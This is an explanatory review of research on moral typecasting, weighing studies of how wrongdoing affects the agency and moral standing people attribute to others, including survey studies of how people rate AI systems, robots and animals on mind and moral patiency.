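The table gives average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, from this study and the next two by Khamitov and colleagues. They measured moral standing by asking, for example, how wrong it would be to harm the person and how much the person deserves protection.

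| Person or company | Mental agency | Moral standing |
|---|---|---|
| David, shelter volunteer | 5.29 | 6.06 |
| David, perfume seller | 5.65 | 6.03 |
| David, hot-sauce prankster | 4.44 | 4.46 |
| Cigarette company, less harmful product | 4.79 | 4.81 |
| Cigarette company, harm not mentioned | 4.19 | 4.96 |
| Cigarette company, more harmful product | 4.03 | 4.07 |
| Ryan, teacher | 5.86 | 6.33 |
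| Ryan, fraudster | 4.14 | 4.13 |
| Ryan, would-be bus hijacker | 3.60 | 3.94 |

The study used an invented cigarette company, Initrode, to vary the harm while keeping the activity the same. The 98 participants attributed more agency to the company when its product was described as less harmful than when it was described as more harmful or when harm wasn't mentioned. Their ratings in the last two cases didn't reliably differ. Participants may therefore have seen the maker of a safer cigarette as clever without seeing the maker of a more harmful one as stupid. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020) later compared the same two theories using robots.

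Study 4 used three descriptions of Ryan Macey, a 41-year-old from Sydney, to compare two crimes of different severity. In the first, he is a teacher. In the second, he steals almost $127,000 that clients, including family and friends, had given him to invest. In the third, he boards a bus with a knife, forces the driver off, fails to start the engine and lunges at a policeman with a chisel. The 84 participants attributed less agency to the hijacker than to the fraudster, and less to the fraudster than to the teacher.

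The hijacker's low rating makes sense, because he bungled a reckless crime. The fraudster's is harder to explain, because taking money from six people over more than two years requires planning, memory and some self-control, yet he scored 1.72 points below the teacher. By the same calculation, the three moral items could explain the whole gap only if each fell by about four points. If people were inferring his abilities from his conduct, they should have rated him highly on planning, so his rating looks more like general disapproval.

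### Inference and the wish to punish

Study 5 compared the two explanations for the loss of agency. John is again a mugger, and 114 participants each read one of four versions of his story. He mugs people either for money to feed himself or for fun, and his victim is either a gang member or the participant's mother. If people infer low agency from senseless behaviour, they should attribute less agency to John when he mugs for fun. If they deny agency to justify punishment, they should attribute less to him when he mugs their mother.

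Participants gave the hungry mugger more agency (3.79) than the one who mugged for fun (3.26). The victim's identity made no detectable difference to agency ratings, although it greatly affected the wish for revenge, which averaged 5.33 when the victim was the participant's mother and 3.34 when the victim was a gang member. This is fairly good evidence that participants inferred agency from the mugger's motive. It is more convincing than the comparison of muggers with shop workers, because participants had reason to dislike both muggers.

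Revenge did affect the other measure, with participants dehumanizing John more if he had mugged their mother. Khamitov and colleagues suggest that people who want to punish someone have conflicting motives. Seeing him as less human makes punishing him easier, but seeing him as incapable might excuse him, as the law excuses children. People might therefore deny an offender's warmth and refinement while still granting him enough agency to be held responsible for what he did.

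Everyone in Study 5 read about a mugger, so the study explains why one mugger seems to have less agency than another, but it doesn't establish that the same inference explains why muggers seem to have less agency than shop workers. Participants also saw even the hungry man's crime as far from rational, rating it 2.07 out of 7, compared with 1.45 for the crime committed for fun.

### Agency and moral standing fall together

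In all six studies, before any adjustment for liking, the people or companies that did the most harm also had the least moral standing. Khamitov and colleagues argue that this happens partly because people see them as having less agency. They used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through another factor and a part that doesn't. In Study 1, each step from the charitable John to the shop worker to the mugger lowered John's moral standing by about 1.1 points. Of this, 0.48 ran through lower agency and 0.63 did not.

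People attributed less agency to the mugger and also thought he deserved less protection. This is the opposite of the trade-off in the 2009 experiments, where the disabled man seemed less of an agent but more of a patient.

Study 5 also measured perceived experience, which fell along with agency. Participants rated the man who mugged for fun as less capable of feeling (4.81) than the hungry one (5.23). Those who rated John higher on agency also tended to rate him higher on experience (r = 0.62).

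It is less clear that lower agency causes lower moral standing. Mediation analysis assumes an order of events, and participants could just as well have decided that the mugger deserved nothing and then marked down his abilities. In Study 2a, the three versions of John no longer differed in moral standing after adjusting for liking. In Study 3, participants rated the company whose description didn't mention harm only slightly higher in agency than the most harmful one, but they gave it the highest moral standing of the three.

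The mediation result also depends on which other measures the analysis includes. In Study 4, lower agency explained part of the loss of moral standing even with dehumanization included. In Study 5, agency explained almost none of it once the analysis included both dehumanization and experience. These measures overlap too much to tell from the data which of them explains the loss. The six studies do support the simpler claim that perceived agency and moral standing fall together when someone does harm.

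### Whether blame measures agency

Khamitov and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Gray and Wegner partly to how agency is measured. The 2009 experiments mostly measured moral agency by how much blame or praise someone deserved, how responsible he was, or how intentional his act was. Khamitov and colleagues object that blame may follow from seeing agency in a person but is not agency itself. They add that intention requires only acting to achieve a goal, not having much reason, imagination or self-control.

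Suppose a driver loses his temper and rams the car in front. Most people would blame him severely and say he had shown almost no self-control. That lack of self-control might even be what they blame him for. Researchers would therefore conclude that people see a lot of agency in him if they measured agency by blame, but very little if they measured it by self-control.

Judgments of intention can go wrong in a similar way. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, describes a well-known example in which a chief executive starts a profitable programme that will affect the environment, and doesn't care how. If the programme harms the environment, people say he harmed it intentionally, but if it helps, they say he didn't help intentionally. He did the same planning in both cases, so we can't infer from the difference in perceived intention how capable of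 planning he seems.

There is direct evidence that people do not always assign blame in proportion to the mental agency they see in someone. Bastian and colleagues expected people to blame dehumanized offenders more, even though seeing a man as an animal might be a reason to excuse him. They found a modest correlation of 0.24 between dehumanization and blame, after controlling for the type of crime. Participants also dehumanized the fraudster less than the child molester but blamed him almost as much (6.59 versus 6.71 out of 7).

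Still, Khamitov and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of agency can excuse someone from blame, as with mental impairment. People seem to distinguish between a man who cannot control himself and one who could but doesn't bother. A single question about self-control may not separate the two, which is also a problem for Khamitov and colleagues' own measure.

### Whether typecasting concerns only responsibility

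A defender of typecasting can accept nearly all of these results and deny that they matter, because someone can plan badly and lose his temper while still having full moral agency. On this view, the mugger is more responsible than the shop worker, so people will see him as less of a patient. The mugger did lose moral standing, and for the defender it doesn't matter whether he also seems bad at making plans.

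Gray and Wegner had already drawn this distinction when they compared the software executive with the psychopath, so the reply isn't ad hoc.

Research on free will also helps defend typecasting, because free will is closer to responsibility than planning or memory is. Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014), in *Free to punish*, found that people attribute more free will to someone who behaves immorally than to someone who does something neutral. Monroe and Ysidron (2021) got mixed results when they tried to replicate work of this kind, but they did replicate this finding. Clark, in *Are Morally Good Actions Ever Free?*, found that people also attribute more free will to good actions than to neutral ones. Typecasting requires both good and bad actions to rank above neutral ones in this way.

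These findings suggest another way to read the ratings of John. If people think that a mugger acts freely, they presumably think that he could have stopped himself. When they rate him low on the capacity for self-restraint, they may mean that he doesn't restrain himself. In that case, Khamitov and colleagues partly measured character rather than capacity.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) shows that wrongdoing can appear to raise or lower "moral agency" depending on whether the questions are about bad or good actions. Some participants read about a human personal assistant who deliberately installs malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind, while others read about an assistant who installs ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do various good and bad things, which the researchers treated as positive and negative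 moral agency. They rated the assistant who installed malicious software as more likely to do bad things (5.30 against 2.67) and less likely to do good ones (2.96 against 5.08).

Typecasting's proponents have claimed more than the reply allows. In 2009, Gray and Wegner wrote that moral agents should seem to have less of the mental capacities of patients, and patients less of those of agents. Taken literally, this implies that a victim will seem worse at planning, but not quite that a villain will seem better at it. Gray and Wegner then spelled out the prediction in terms of pain, pleasure and blame, which fits the narrow reading.

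In the study of 14 people that included Hitler and Mother Teresa, participants also rated how much thought each person gives to behaviour before acting. Gray and Wegner used this as a second measure of moral agency, and it correlated at 0.80 with the amount of blame or praise deserved. Forethought is part of mental agency on any definition, and participants tended to see more of it in the people who deserved the most blame or praise, the reverse of what happened to John.

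The choice of wrongdoers may explain the difference. Hitler and Osama bin Laden organised large groups of people over many years, while John mugs strangers at night. People could reasonably infer forethought from the first kind of wrongdoing and a lack of it from the second. That would fit the inference explanation from Study 5, but it would rule out any general claim that doing evil raises or lowers perceived mental agency. The fraudster is harder to explain this way, since he planned carefully and still scored low.

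Gray later stated the broader claim outright in *Moral Transformation* (2010), which defined agency as the capacity for self-control, tenacity and personal strength, and claimed that people see those who do good or evil as having more of it. In Harvard's *Strength in naughty or nice* (2010), Gray said that people think those who do good or evil have more willpower. The 2012 paper by Gray and colleagues also matched moral agents to the mental dimension of agency. Varshney's recent restatement of the theory still defines agency as the capacity for intentional thought, planning and causal action, and treats it as inversely proportional to vulnerability. Anyone who defends typecasting as a theory of responsibility alone is therefore revising it.

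Gray's main evidence in 2010 was about how long people can endure discomfort after imagining a deed, not how much agency others see in them. In one experiment, people held up a five-pound weight while writing a story about themselves. Those who wrote about harming someone held it for about 61 seconds, those who wrote about helping for 58, and those who wrote about doing some work for 53 or 54. Endurance is also a different kind of self-control from the kind a mugger lacks, since someone can hold up a weight for a long time and still be unable to keep his temper.

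The narrower theory also has less to explain. Unsurprisingly, people blame a mugger more than a shop worker, so the interesting prediction is that they will also see the mugger as feeling less. But the dehumanization view, on which people see offenders as cold and unemotional, predicts this too. Khamitov and colleagues suggest that people may infer from a harmful act that the person is callous, without any trade-off against agency.

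People who do good are a better test of typecasting than wrongdoers, because neither dehumanization nor callousness is a reason to think they feel less. Participants in 2009 expected the environmental protester to feel less pain from the coffee than his follower, which supports typecasting. In the studies by Khamitov and colleagues, however, participants gave benefactors about as much moral standing as people who had done nothing remarkable. The charitable John scored 6.12 and the shop worker 5.89, a difference that was not statistically significant. People may think a good man can take more pain without thinking he deserves less protection from it.

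## The case that morality does not reduce to one agent and one patient

Typecasting starts from the premise that every moral act needs both an agent and a patient. In *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting*, the philosopher Arico (2012) rejects that premise, arguing that a definition of morality built on such pairs is far too narrow to cover all of morality, or even all of moral psychology. He also argues that the 2009 experiments wouldn't establish typecasting even if the definition were right.

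Several of the works he cites belong to virtue ethics, the moral tradition that puts a person's character ahead of rules and consequences. On that view, a castaway who sinks into self-pity may be failing morally, even though there is nobody else on the island for him to wrong.

Arico denies that the experiments show that seeing someone as a moral agent and seeing them as a moral patient exclude each other. The ratings of Matthew and Chris, who followed a mafia boss's orders, support him. Each man scored above the middle of the scale for both moral agency and feeling, so people saw each of them as both an agent and a patient, in different proportions. This is a bigger problem for the strict version of typecasting that Gray and colleagues proposed in 2012 than for the milder 2009 version.

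Arico also denies that the experiments show one judgment affecting the other and suggests the differences come from other features of the characters. This explanation is plausible for the orphan and the pilot on the train, but less so for the unpaid restaurant bill and the flight bookings.

The dispute about the definition is separate from the dispute about the data. Whether every wrong has a victim does not depend on whether the experiments are sound.

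### Wrongs with no evident victim

In their 2012 paper, Gray and colleagues called perceived suffering "a core feature of all immoral acts". The psychologists who commented on the paper focused their criticism on this definition, looking for acts that people condemn without perceiving any suffering.

Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012), in *Is Anything Sacred Anymore?*, draw their counterexamples from sacred values, which people refuse to trade at any price. One of the three had spent 25 years wearing a gold necklace given by a mother who later died. It might sell for $200, but its owner found the thought of selling it for twenty times as much revolting. Their main political example is the Obama administration's rule that church-affiliated employers must offer health insurance that covers contraception. The rule didn't require anyone to use contraception, and a revised version made the insurers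 pay, but many conservatives were still outraged. On the left, many supporters of same-sex marriage objected to California's domestic partnerships, which, according to the paper, carried the same rights as marriage.

People also sometimes prefer the option that does more harm. For example, many think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five workmen. This example seems weaker, because pushing someone to his death is a very clear case of an agent harming a patient. Gray and colleagues can say that people react to the vivid agent and patient on the bridge and give less weight to the five workmen on the track.

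Other critics think people mainly judge character. Pizarro, Tannenbaum and Uhlmann (2012), in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, describe a study about a man who learns that his girlfriend has been unfaithful and beats either her or her cat. Participants thought beating the girlfriend was more harmful and morally worse, but that the man who beat the cat had the worse character. In another study, participants blamed people who bet that a natural disaster would happen within a year. The disaster would have victims, but the gamblers could not have caused it.

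Pizarro and colleagues suggest, as a possible compromise, that people condemn harmless acts because they expect the person to do harm later. They cite a study in which a candidate for chief executive asks for a marble table engraved with his own face. Participants thought he was more likely to do the company serious damage. However, Pizarro and colleagues don't know whether such fears cause the bad opinion of his character or result from it.

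Bauman, Wisneski and Skitka (2012) argue in *Cubist Consequentialism* that the dyad leaves out duty. They cite research on why people with strong moral convictions about an issue are more willing to vote and campaign. It found that a sense of obligation and the pride people expected to feel explained this willingness, but expecting to make a difference did not.

Bauman and colleagues also point to judgments about whole societies. Someone may approve of paying each employee on merit and still object to the resulting gap between groups, even if nobody intended it. To fit this objection into the dyad, one has to treat a nation as a mind that acts or suffers. Gray and colleagues cite evidence that people do attribute minds to groups, but Bauman and colleagues find this somewhat implausible.

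### Wrongs done to oneself

Gray and colleagues had dealt with suicide by saying that people find a second party, such as the bereaved family. If so, people who condemn suicide should do so mainly because of the harm. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014), in *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*, argue from their own data that purity matters more. (Purity here covers ideas such as defiling the body or tainting the soul.)

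Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017), in *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, found that observers give relatively more weight to the damage people do to themselves, as opposed to others, when judging impure acts than when judging harmful ones.

A defender could reply that a man who taints his own soul is still a victim, since Gray and colleagues allow for spiritual suffering. But his act involves only one person, and typecasting needs two. If people can see him as both the agent and the patient of a single act, the structure of moral acts gives them no reason to cast him as only one of the two.

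### A template with exceptions

The first defence of the dyad is that it was meant as a template, not a strict definition. Gray and Schein explain this with birds in *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies* (2012), which appeared in the same journal issue as Arico's critique but was not a reply to it. Most people picture a bird as small, feathered, flying and seed-eating. Penguins and vultures don't fit this picture, but they don't show that it is wrong, because concepts have fuzzy edges and some members are more typical than others. By analogy, a victimless wrong is a less typical example of immorality than murder.

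If harm is typical of wrongdoing, it should come to mind first. Gray and colleagues report a study in which about 100 people from various cultures each named one morally wrong act. Murder, rape and other intentional harm made up 51 percent of the answers, stealing 19 percent, cheating or lying 10 percent and adultery 7 percent.

This is decent evidence that harm is central, but the critics mostly accept that. They object to the stronger claim that all morality comes down to harm. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, which sets out a rival theory, points out that supporters of the dyad talk about prototypes while also stating what look like necessary and sufficient conditions. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto made a similar complaint in a blog post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They compared the theory to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which behaved differently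 during emissions tests. In their view, its supporters advertise the stronger claim but test only the claim that harm matters most. The three have their own rival theory, which proposes at least five basic moral concerns, but their distinction between the two claims is fair.

If moral acts usually involve two parties but sometimes only one, the argument from structure can support at most a tendency to typecast people as either agents or patients.

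### Supplying the missing victim

The second line of defence is that fewer moral cases lack an agent or a patient than the critics think. According to Gray and colleagues, people who see a wrongdoer infer a victim, and vice versa. They call this dyadic completion and compare it to an optical illusion in which three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. Gray and Schein say that an act that looks victimless to researchers may not look that way to participants.

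They illustrate this with a story about a prince whose kingdom has only one rule. He meets an orphan called Viola while riding through a forest at dusk, checks that they are alone and decides to break the rule. Readers fear for Viola, although they aren't told what the rule is and the prince might be about to adopt her illegally. But he also smiles slyly when he learns that she has no parents, so readers would probably fear for her even if the story never mentioned a rule.

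Gray and colleagues use the same idea to explain what psychologists call moral dumbfounding. Many people condemn sex between siblings even after hearing that the pair used protection and enjoyed it, but can't say why. Gray and colleagues compare them to someone on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon who knows it is safe but is still afraid of the drop. On this account, people may still feel that somebody was hurt even after agreeing that nobody was.

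In one study, participants rated five kinds of wrongs and said whether each had a victim. Participants, including conservatives, saw victims of disloyalty, disobedience and impurity as well as of harm and unfairness. The researchers had told everyone not to justify their answers, to discourage them from inventing victims to excuse their disapproval.

Another study asked people to read about someone burning a flag, then rate either how painful two injuries would be (a cut finger and a stubbed toe) or how disgusting two foods would be (a glass of vinegar and a tin of sardines). Those who condemned the flag burning more also rated the injuries as more painful, but they didn't rate the foods as more disgusting, so a generally sour mood doesn't explain the result. But Gray and colleagues also report that conservatives see more feeling in other people than liberals do, so conservatives may rate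 injuries as more painful whether or not they have just read about flag burning. Asking some participants to rate the injuries before reading about the flag would help rule this out.

In a third study, people responded faster to the word "harmful" after seeing "unfair", "disloyal" or "impure" than to those words after seeing "harmful". This suggests that other wrongs bring harm to mind, but it doesn't show that people see a victim in them, because one word can bring another to mind by association alone, as "salt" does with "pepper".

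Gray and colleagues cite an experiment on the opposite inference, from victim to wrongdoer, in which one party decided how to split some money. People who received an unfair share were more likely to think that somebody had intended it. Gray and colleagues also mention a pig that a court hanged after it was found beside a dead child, and a study in which strong belief in God was more common in US states with worse health. The experiment is the strongest evidence of the three. The study of states is weaker because sick people may turn to God for comfort without holding God responsible for their illness.

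### Whether the harm or the condemnation comes first

Ditto and colleagues accept that dyadic completion happens but think it supports a different theory. They argue that people can condemn an act before they see any harm in it, then come to believe in a harm that makes sense of their reaction. They cite House Speaker John Boehner's claim that the contraception rule "harms some of our nation's most vital institutions", which looks to them like a belief that followed from the outrage.

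They support this with an experiment on the death penalty. Participants read an essay arguing either that executions are wrong in themselves or that they are the only just response to murder. Neither essay mentioned consequences. Those who read the essay against executions were then less convinced that executions deter crime and gave higher estimates of how often innocent people are executed, so a purely moral argument had changed their beliefs about harm.

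This is good evidence that condemning an act can lead people to see harm in it, but it doesn't rule out the reverse. Ditto and colleagues think both happen. Telling participants not to justify themselves, as in the study of five kinds of wrong, doesn't settle this either, because people may adjust their beliefs to fit their feelings without meaning to justify anything.

Dyadic completion is also a problem for the stronger theory. If people infer a victim because they already think someone has done wrong, the victim can't be what made the act seem wrong. Gray and Schein could answer that people first notice that someone has broken a norm, then see suffering, and only then judge the act immoral. To test that order, researchers would have to vary how much harm people see in a norm violation, keep everything else the same, and see whether condemnation changes.

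### What would be left of typecasting

No experiment can settle the part of the dispute about what counts as harm. Gray and colleagues include emotional damage and even "spiritual destruction". They also treat disgust as a sign of possible suffering, and Ditto and colleagues ask why hunger and thirst wouldn't then count too. The scope of "moral" is just as unclear. Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023), in *Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It*, observe that research articles in moral psychology seldom define the term.

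A narrower definition makes the theory easier to test. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, a later statement of the view, requires two perceived minds, one of which intentionally causes damage to the other. The bet made by the man who gambles on an earthquake doesn't meet that definition, so supporters would have to show that people wrongly think he helped cause the earthquake, or that they see some other victim.

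Even if the critics are right that people condemn some acts without seeing a victim, typecasting could still hold for plain cases of harm and help, such as framing a colleague or rescuing hostages, which make up most of the 2009 stories. To test whether it extends beyond these cases, researchers could describe one man who burns a flag in private and another who robs a neighbour, choosing acts that participants condemn equally. If only the robber seems less sensitive to pain than an ordinary man, typecasting depends on a visible victim. If both men seem less sensitive, it doesn't, but researchers would also need to ask participants whether they saw a victim of the flag burning before attributing the result to dyadic completion.

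Typecasting would be weaker as a general account of how people sort entities. People can decide that a frog feels pain without seeing it help or harm anyone. A theory about the roles in moral acts doesn't explain such first impressions, only how they change once people learn that the entity has harmed or helped someone, or been harmed or helped.

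## The case that seeing more mind raises both

People form an impression of a frog or a robot before they see it help or hurt anyone. On the fourth view of how moral agency and moral patiency are related, this impression is mainly a judgment of how much mind it has. The more mind people see in something, on this view, the more responsible they hold it and the more protection they think it deserves, so they assign a lot of both to an adult and none to a stone.

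This case has no named theory or founding paper. It rests on separate findings and on remarks researchers made while writing about something else. One of the clearest remarks is in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, a 2010 review that typecasting's two proposers helped write, which says that seeing a mind in an entity gives it moral rights and also makes its actions meaningful. *Social Cognition Unbound*, an article on why people treat gods, computers and genes as if they were human, likewise links seeming human to being accountable and to deserving moral care.

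*Who Sees Human?* adds evidence from a questionnaire that measures how readily a person sees human qualities in things that aren't human. People with high scores tend to show an agent more moral concern and hold it more responsible. We wouldn't expect this if people traded moral concern off against responsibility, although some high scorers may just give stronger answers to every question.

### Whether planning earns protection

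All sides can agree that people hold good planners responsible and protect things that feel. They disagree about whether people also protect an entity more because it can plan, and hold it more responsible because it can feel. Gray and Schein tie responsibility to mental agency and rights to experience, which suggests that both of these effects should be close to zero. On the broad reading of typecasting, which assigns mental agency to moral agents, people should protect an entity somewhat less if it plans better, whereas the general-mind view predicts that they will protect it more.

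In the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, both crossed correlations were positive, which faintly hints at this, but they were weak enough to have arisen by chance.

Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, argued from a series of experiments that people ordinarily judge moral standing by two independent cues, experience and agency. By agency they mean complexity of thought and way of life. They suggest that philosophers who base moral standing on the capacity for pleasure and pain, and those who base it on sophistication of mind, each draw on one of these ordinary cues. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that this differs from earlier work, which had tied moral standing almost entirely to experience.

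Two cues that add up are not quite the same as one overall amount of mind. The single scale that Tzelios and colleagues found, with rocks and chairs at one end and human adults at the other, fits a simpler version of the view, in which people make one judgment of how much mind something has, and both responsibility and protection follow from it. But their participants rated about 40 things, as different as a chair, a virus and a teenager, on fewer than a dozen capacities. With such varied entities and so few questions, a second dimension would have shown up only if it were very strong.

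### Twenty-six entities

Ladak and colleagues collected ratings that allow a much better test, and they used real AI systems. Their 975 participants lived in the United States and matched its population in age, sex and ethnicity. (Another 133 people finished the survey but failed at least one of its four attention checks.)

Fourteen of the 26 entities were AI systems. They included the chatbots ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa, the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Cicero, and a Tesla Full Self-Driving car. Four others were robots: Roomba, which vacuums floors; Spot, which has four legs and inspects industrial sites; Sophia, which looks human; and Jennie, a puppy designed to keep people company. The other twelve entities included a plate, a rock, a hard drive, a river, a corporation, several animals, a toddler and an adult human.

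Each participant saw a random 13 of these, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered eight questions about each on a scale from 0 to 100. Two questions were about mental agency, two about moral agency, two about experience (pain and pleasure), and two about moral patiency (how wrong it would be for someone to harm the entity, and how much moral concern it deserves).

The table shows the lowest and highest average rating among the AIs on each scale, with the lowest-rated entity overall and the adult human for comparison.

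| Scale | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental agency | Rock, 4.01 | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.64 | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.33 | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla car, 54.58 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.74 | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | 95.39 |

The adult human scored highest on all four scales, and household objects scored at or near the bottom. The general-mind view predicts this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can see an entity only as an agent or only as a patient.

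The AIs fell in between, but their position varied by scale. Participants rated the Tesla car about as high in moral agency as a chimpanzee and ChatGPT about as high as a cat, but they rated ChatGPT no higher than a rock in capacity to feel. They rated every AI below the ant in moral patiency.

AIs rated higher in moral agency were often rated higher in moral patiency too. Roomba ranked last in both. Sophia ranked second in moral patiency and in the top four for moral agency, and the Tesla car ranked first in moral agency and fourth in moral patiency.

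### Holding experience constant

Entities that people see as good planners also tend to be entities that they see as able to feel. A chimpanzee may get protection for its cleverness or for its pain, and average ratings can't separate the two. Ladak and colleagues therefore used regression, which estimates how much one rating changes with another while a third stays the same. For the 14 AIs, the results were

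moral patiency = 17.17 + 0.20 × mental agency + 0.43 × experience

moral agency = 31.54 + 0.28 × mental agency + 0.26 × experience.

Suppose two people agree about how much ChatGPT can feel, but one rates its mental agency 50 points higher. The first equation predicts that this person will also rate its moral patiency 10 points higher. If they instead agreed about its mental agency but differed by 50 points on its capacity to feel, the predicted difference in moral patiency would be about 21 points. Capacity to feel therefore has more than twice the effect, but mental agency still raises moral patiency, whereas the broad reading of typecasting implies that it should lower it.

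Both crossed links were positive. Ladak and colleagues had preregistered predictions only for the uncrossed links, from mental agency to moral agency and from experience to moral patiency.

The mixed regression models included a baseline for each participant and each AI. Some people give high ratings to everything, which would by itself make all the ratings rise together. With the baselines included, the coefficients mostly reflect differences between people rating the same AI. For example, people who rate Siri's ability to plan more highly than others do also tend to think harming Siri is more wrong. The adjustment is incomplete because each person rated only about seven AIs, which gives limited data for estimating that person's baseline.

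The control for experience is also incomplete, because it rests on two questions, about pain and pleasure. Someone might think that Sophia is dimly aware of its surroundings but can't feel pain, and might rate it higher on both planning and moral concern because of that awareness. The 0.20 for mental agency would then include some of the effect of experience that the questions missed.

Ladak and colleagues also ran an analysis they describe as exploratory, in which they fitted one model to all 26 entities and let the coefficients differ between AIs and the other entities.

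| Change in the moral rating for each point of | AIs | Other entities |
|---|---|---|
| Mental agency, on moral patiency | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Experience, on moral patiency | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mental agency, on moral agency | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Experience, on moral agency | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Mental agency increased moral patiency about twice as much for AIs as for other entities. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the usual pairings may be less distinct for something that can plan but perhaps can't feel. The difference may also arise because nearly everyone already thinks it very wrong to hurt a toddler or a cat, so their ratings have little room to rise, while the ratings of AIs have plenty.

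The link from experience to moral agency looks much less secure. It was 0.26 when the model covered only AIs, but 0.10 for AIs in the combined model and nearly zero for everything else. There is therefore better evidence that people give more protection to things they think can plan than that they assign more responsibility to things they think can feel.

### Aliens in a fire

Regression can't show that seeing more mind causes people to offer more protection, because people who have grown fond of a chatbot may then start to credit it with plans. Mazor, Risoli and colleagues avoided this problem in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments* by inventing alien species and choosing what each one could do.

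The first experiment had 50 participants, and two larger ones followed. Participants read about eight pairs of species. In one pair, only one species planned ahead. Its members kept a tool they would need later and waited for fruit to ripen before eating it. A fire then trapped a group of each species, and participants had to choose which group to save.

The first person in a chain of ten chose between saving ten planners and ten non-planners. Each time someone saved the planners, the next person faced one more non-planner, and each time someone saved the non-planners, the next person faced one fewer. If planning made no difference, the number of non-planners should have hovered around ten. By the end of the five chains, it averaged 13.6. The chains were too short to settle on how many non-planners people valued as much as ten planners, but they did show that people tended to favor the planners.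 Planning ahead mattered about as much as having red blood and DNA like ours, while body size hardly mattered.

This is stronger evidence than the AI ratings that signs of mental agency can cause people to value a life more. But participants also rated the planners about 11 points higher out of 100 for consciousness, which the experimenters deliberately left undefined. They may have saved the planners because planning suggested richer inner experience, an indirect effect that Gray and Schein could accept.

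Evidence of self-awareness was an exception to this pattern. Some aliens removed a fleck of dirt from their foreheads after seeing it in a mirror, and tried to hide when someone caught them stealing. These signs raised perceived consciousness more than any others, by about 17 points, but the chains ended at only 11.6. So people can see considerably more mind in a species without giving it much more protection.

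The aliens did nothing that anyone might blame them for, so the experiment covers only protection. Ladak and colleagues cite experiments with robots that address responsibility. People held robots more responsible for their choices in moral dilemmas when the robots seemed to have more agency or more experience. They were also more willing to punish robots that looked more human and so seemed better at thinking and language. The review *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* counts mind perception among the influences on both moral agency and moral patiency in AIs. But most of this work measures only one of the two. An experiment that varied perceived mind and measured both in the same people would be more convincing.

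### Protection without much mind

Protection depends on whether people see an entity as able to plan or to feel, not just on the total amount of mind they see in it. Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, an entity's moral standing was most strongly related to its perceived capacity for pleasure and pain.

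Children's views of robots also support this case. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom compared how 415 children and a group of adults judged a boy and a humanoid robot. Children generally thought the robot had a mental life and moral standing. Older children were more likely to deny that it could feel, and they also gave it less moral standing.

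These findings fit Sytsma and Machery's two cues better than they fit a single quantity of mind, as long as experience is the stronger cue. Neither version explains how participants rated the river in the study by Ladak and colleagues. They saw almost no mind in it but rated its moral patiency high, far above that of every AI. They were presumably thinking of the fish and people that depend on the river, or of its beauty.

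Something besides perceived mind affects the ratings of AIs. From Jennie's ratings for mental agency and experience, the first equation predicts a moral patiency of about 29, but participants gave Jennie 36. For Roomba, the equation predicts at least 23, but participants gave it 18. The four AIs with the highest moral patiency (Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the Tesla car) all have physical bodies, and Ladak and colleagues think this may have raised their ratings. A body can't be enough, since Roomba has one too. Perhaps it matters more whether the body looks alive or is expensive to replace. Perceived mental agency and experience accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in the AIs' moral patiency and 11 percent of the variation in their moral agency.

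The Tesla car ranked first in moral agency, but this also had little to do with how much mind people saw in it. Cicero scored higher for mental agency and about the same for experience, yet came near the bottom of the AIs for moral agency. Ladak and colleagues point out that a car can kill people. They add that when an AI causes harm and responsibility is unclear, people may blame whatever was closest to the accident.

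People also may not judge the mind first. According to *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), people who think an AI could have a mind may infer one from its behaviour, but people who find the idea absurd can still respond to that behaviour directly.

### What the ratings leave to typecasting

Gray and Wegner made a claim about deeds, but Ladak and colleagues asked participants what entities are capable of. They described each entity's purpose without mentioning anything it had done to anyone. A participant who gives the Tesla car 30 for moral patiency might well give it 20 after reading that it ran over a cyclist. The positive link between mental agency and moral patiency is therefore evidence against the broad reading of typecasting, but hardly any evidence against the claim about moral deeds.

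The AIs scored higher for moral agency than for moral patiency, and the corporation showed the same pattern more strongly. This looks like typecasting, but the AIs also scored higher for mental agency than for experience, so Gray and Schein's pairing predicts it without any trade-off. The wording of the moral agency question may also have contributed. The question was how wrong it would be for an AI to harm a person, and because harming a person is serious whoever does it, even people who see an AI as a mere machine could give it a higher score.

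Jennie, a robot puppy, had the lowest mental agency of the 14 AIs and the highest moral patiency, much like an infant among adults. This is consistent with the positive coefficient, because the regression gives each AI its own baseline and so does little to explain why one AI ranks above another. People may well see a helpless robot puppy as a natural patient, but Jennie also had the highest rating for experience, which would explain its high moral patiency under both rival accounts. Moreover, typecasting is about moral agency, and participants did not rate Cicero clearly above Jennie on that measure, even though Cicero scored more than 17 points higher on mental agency.

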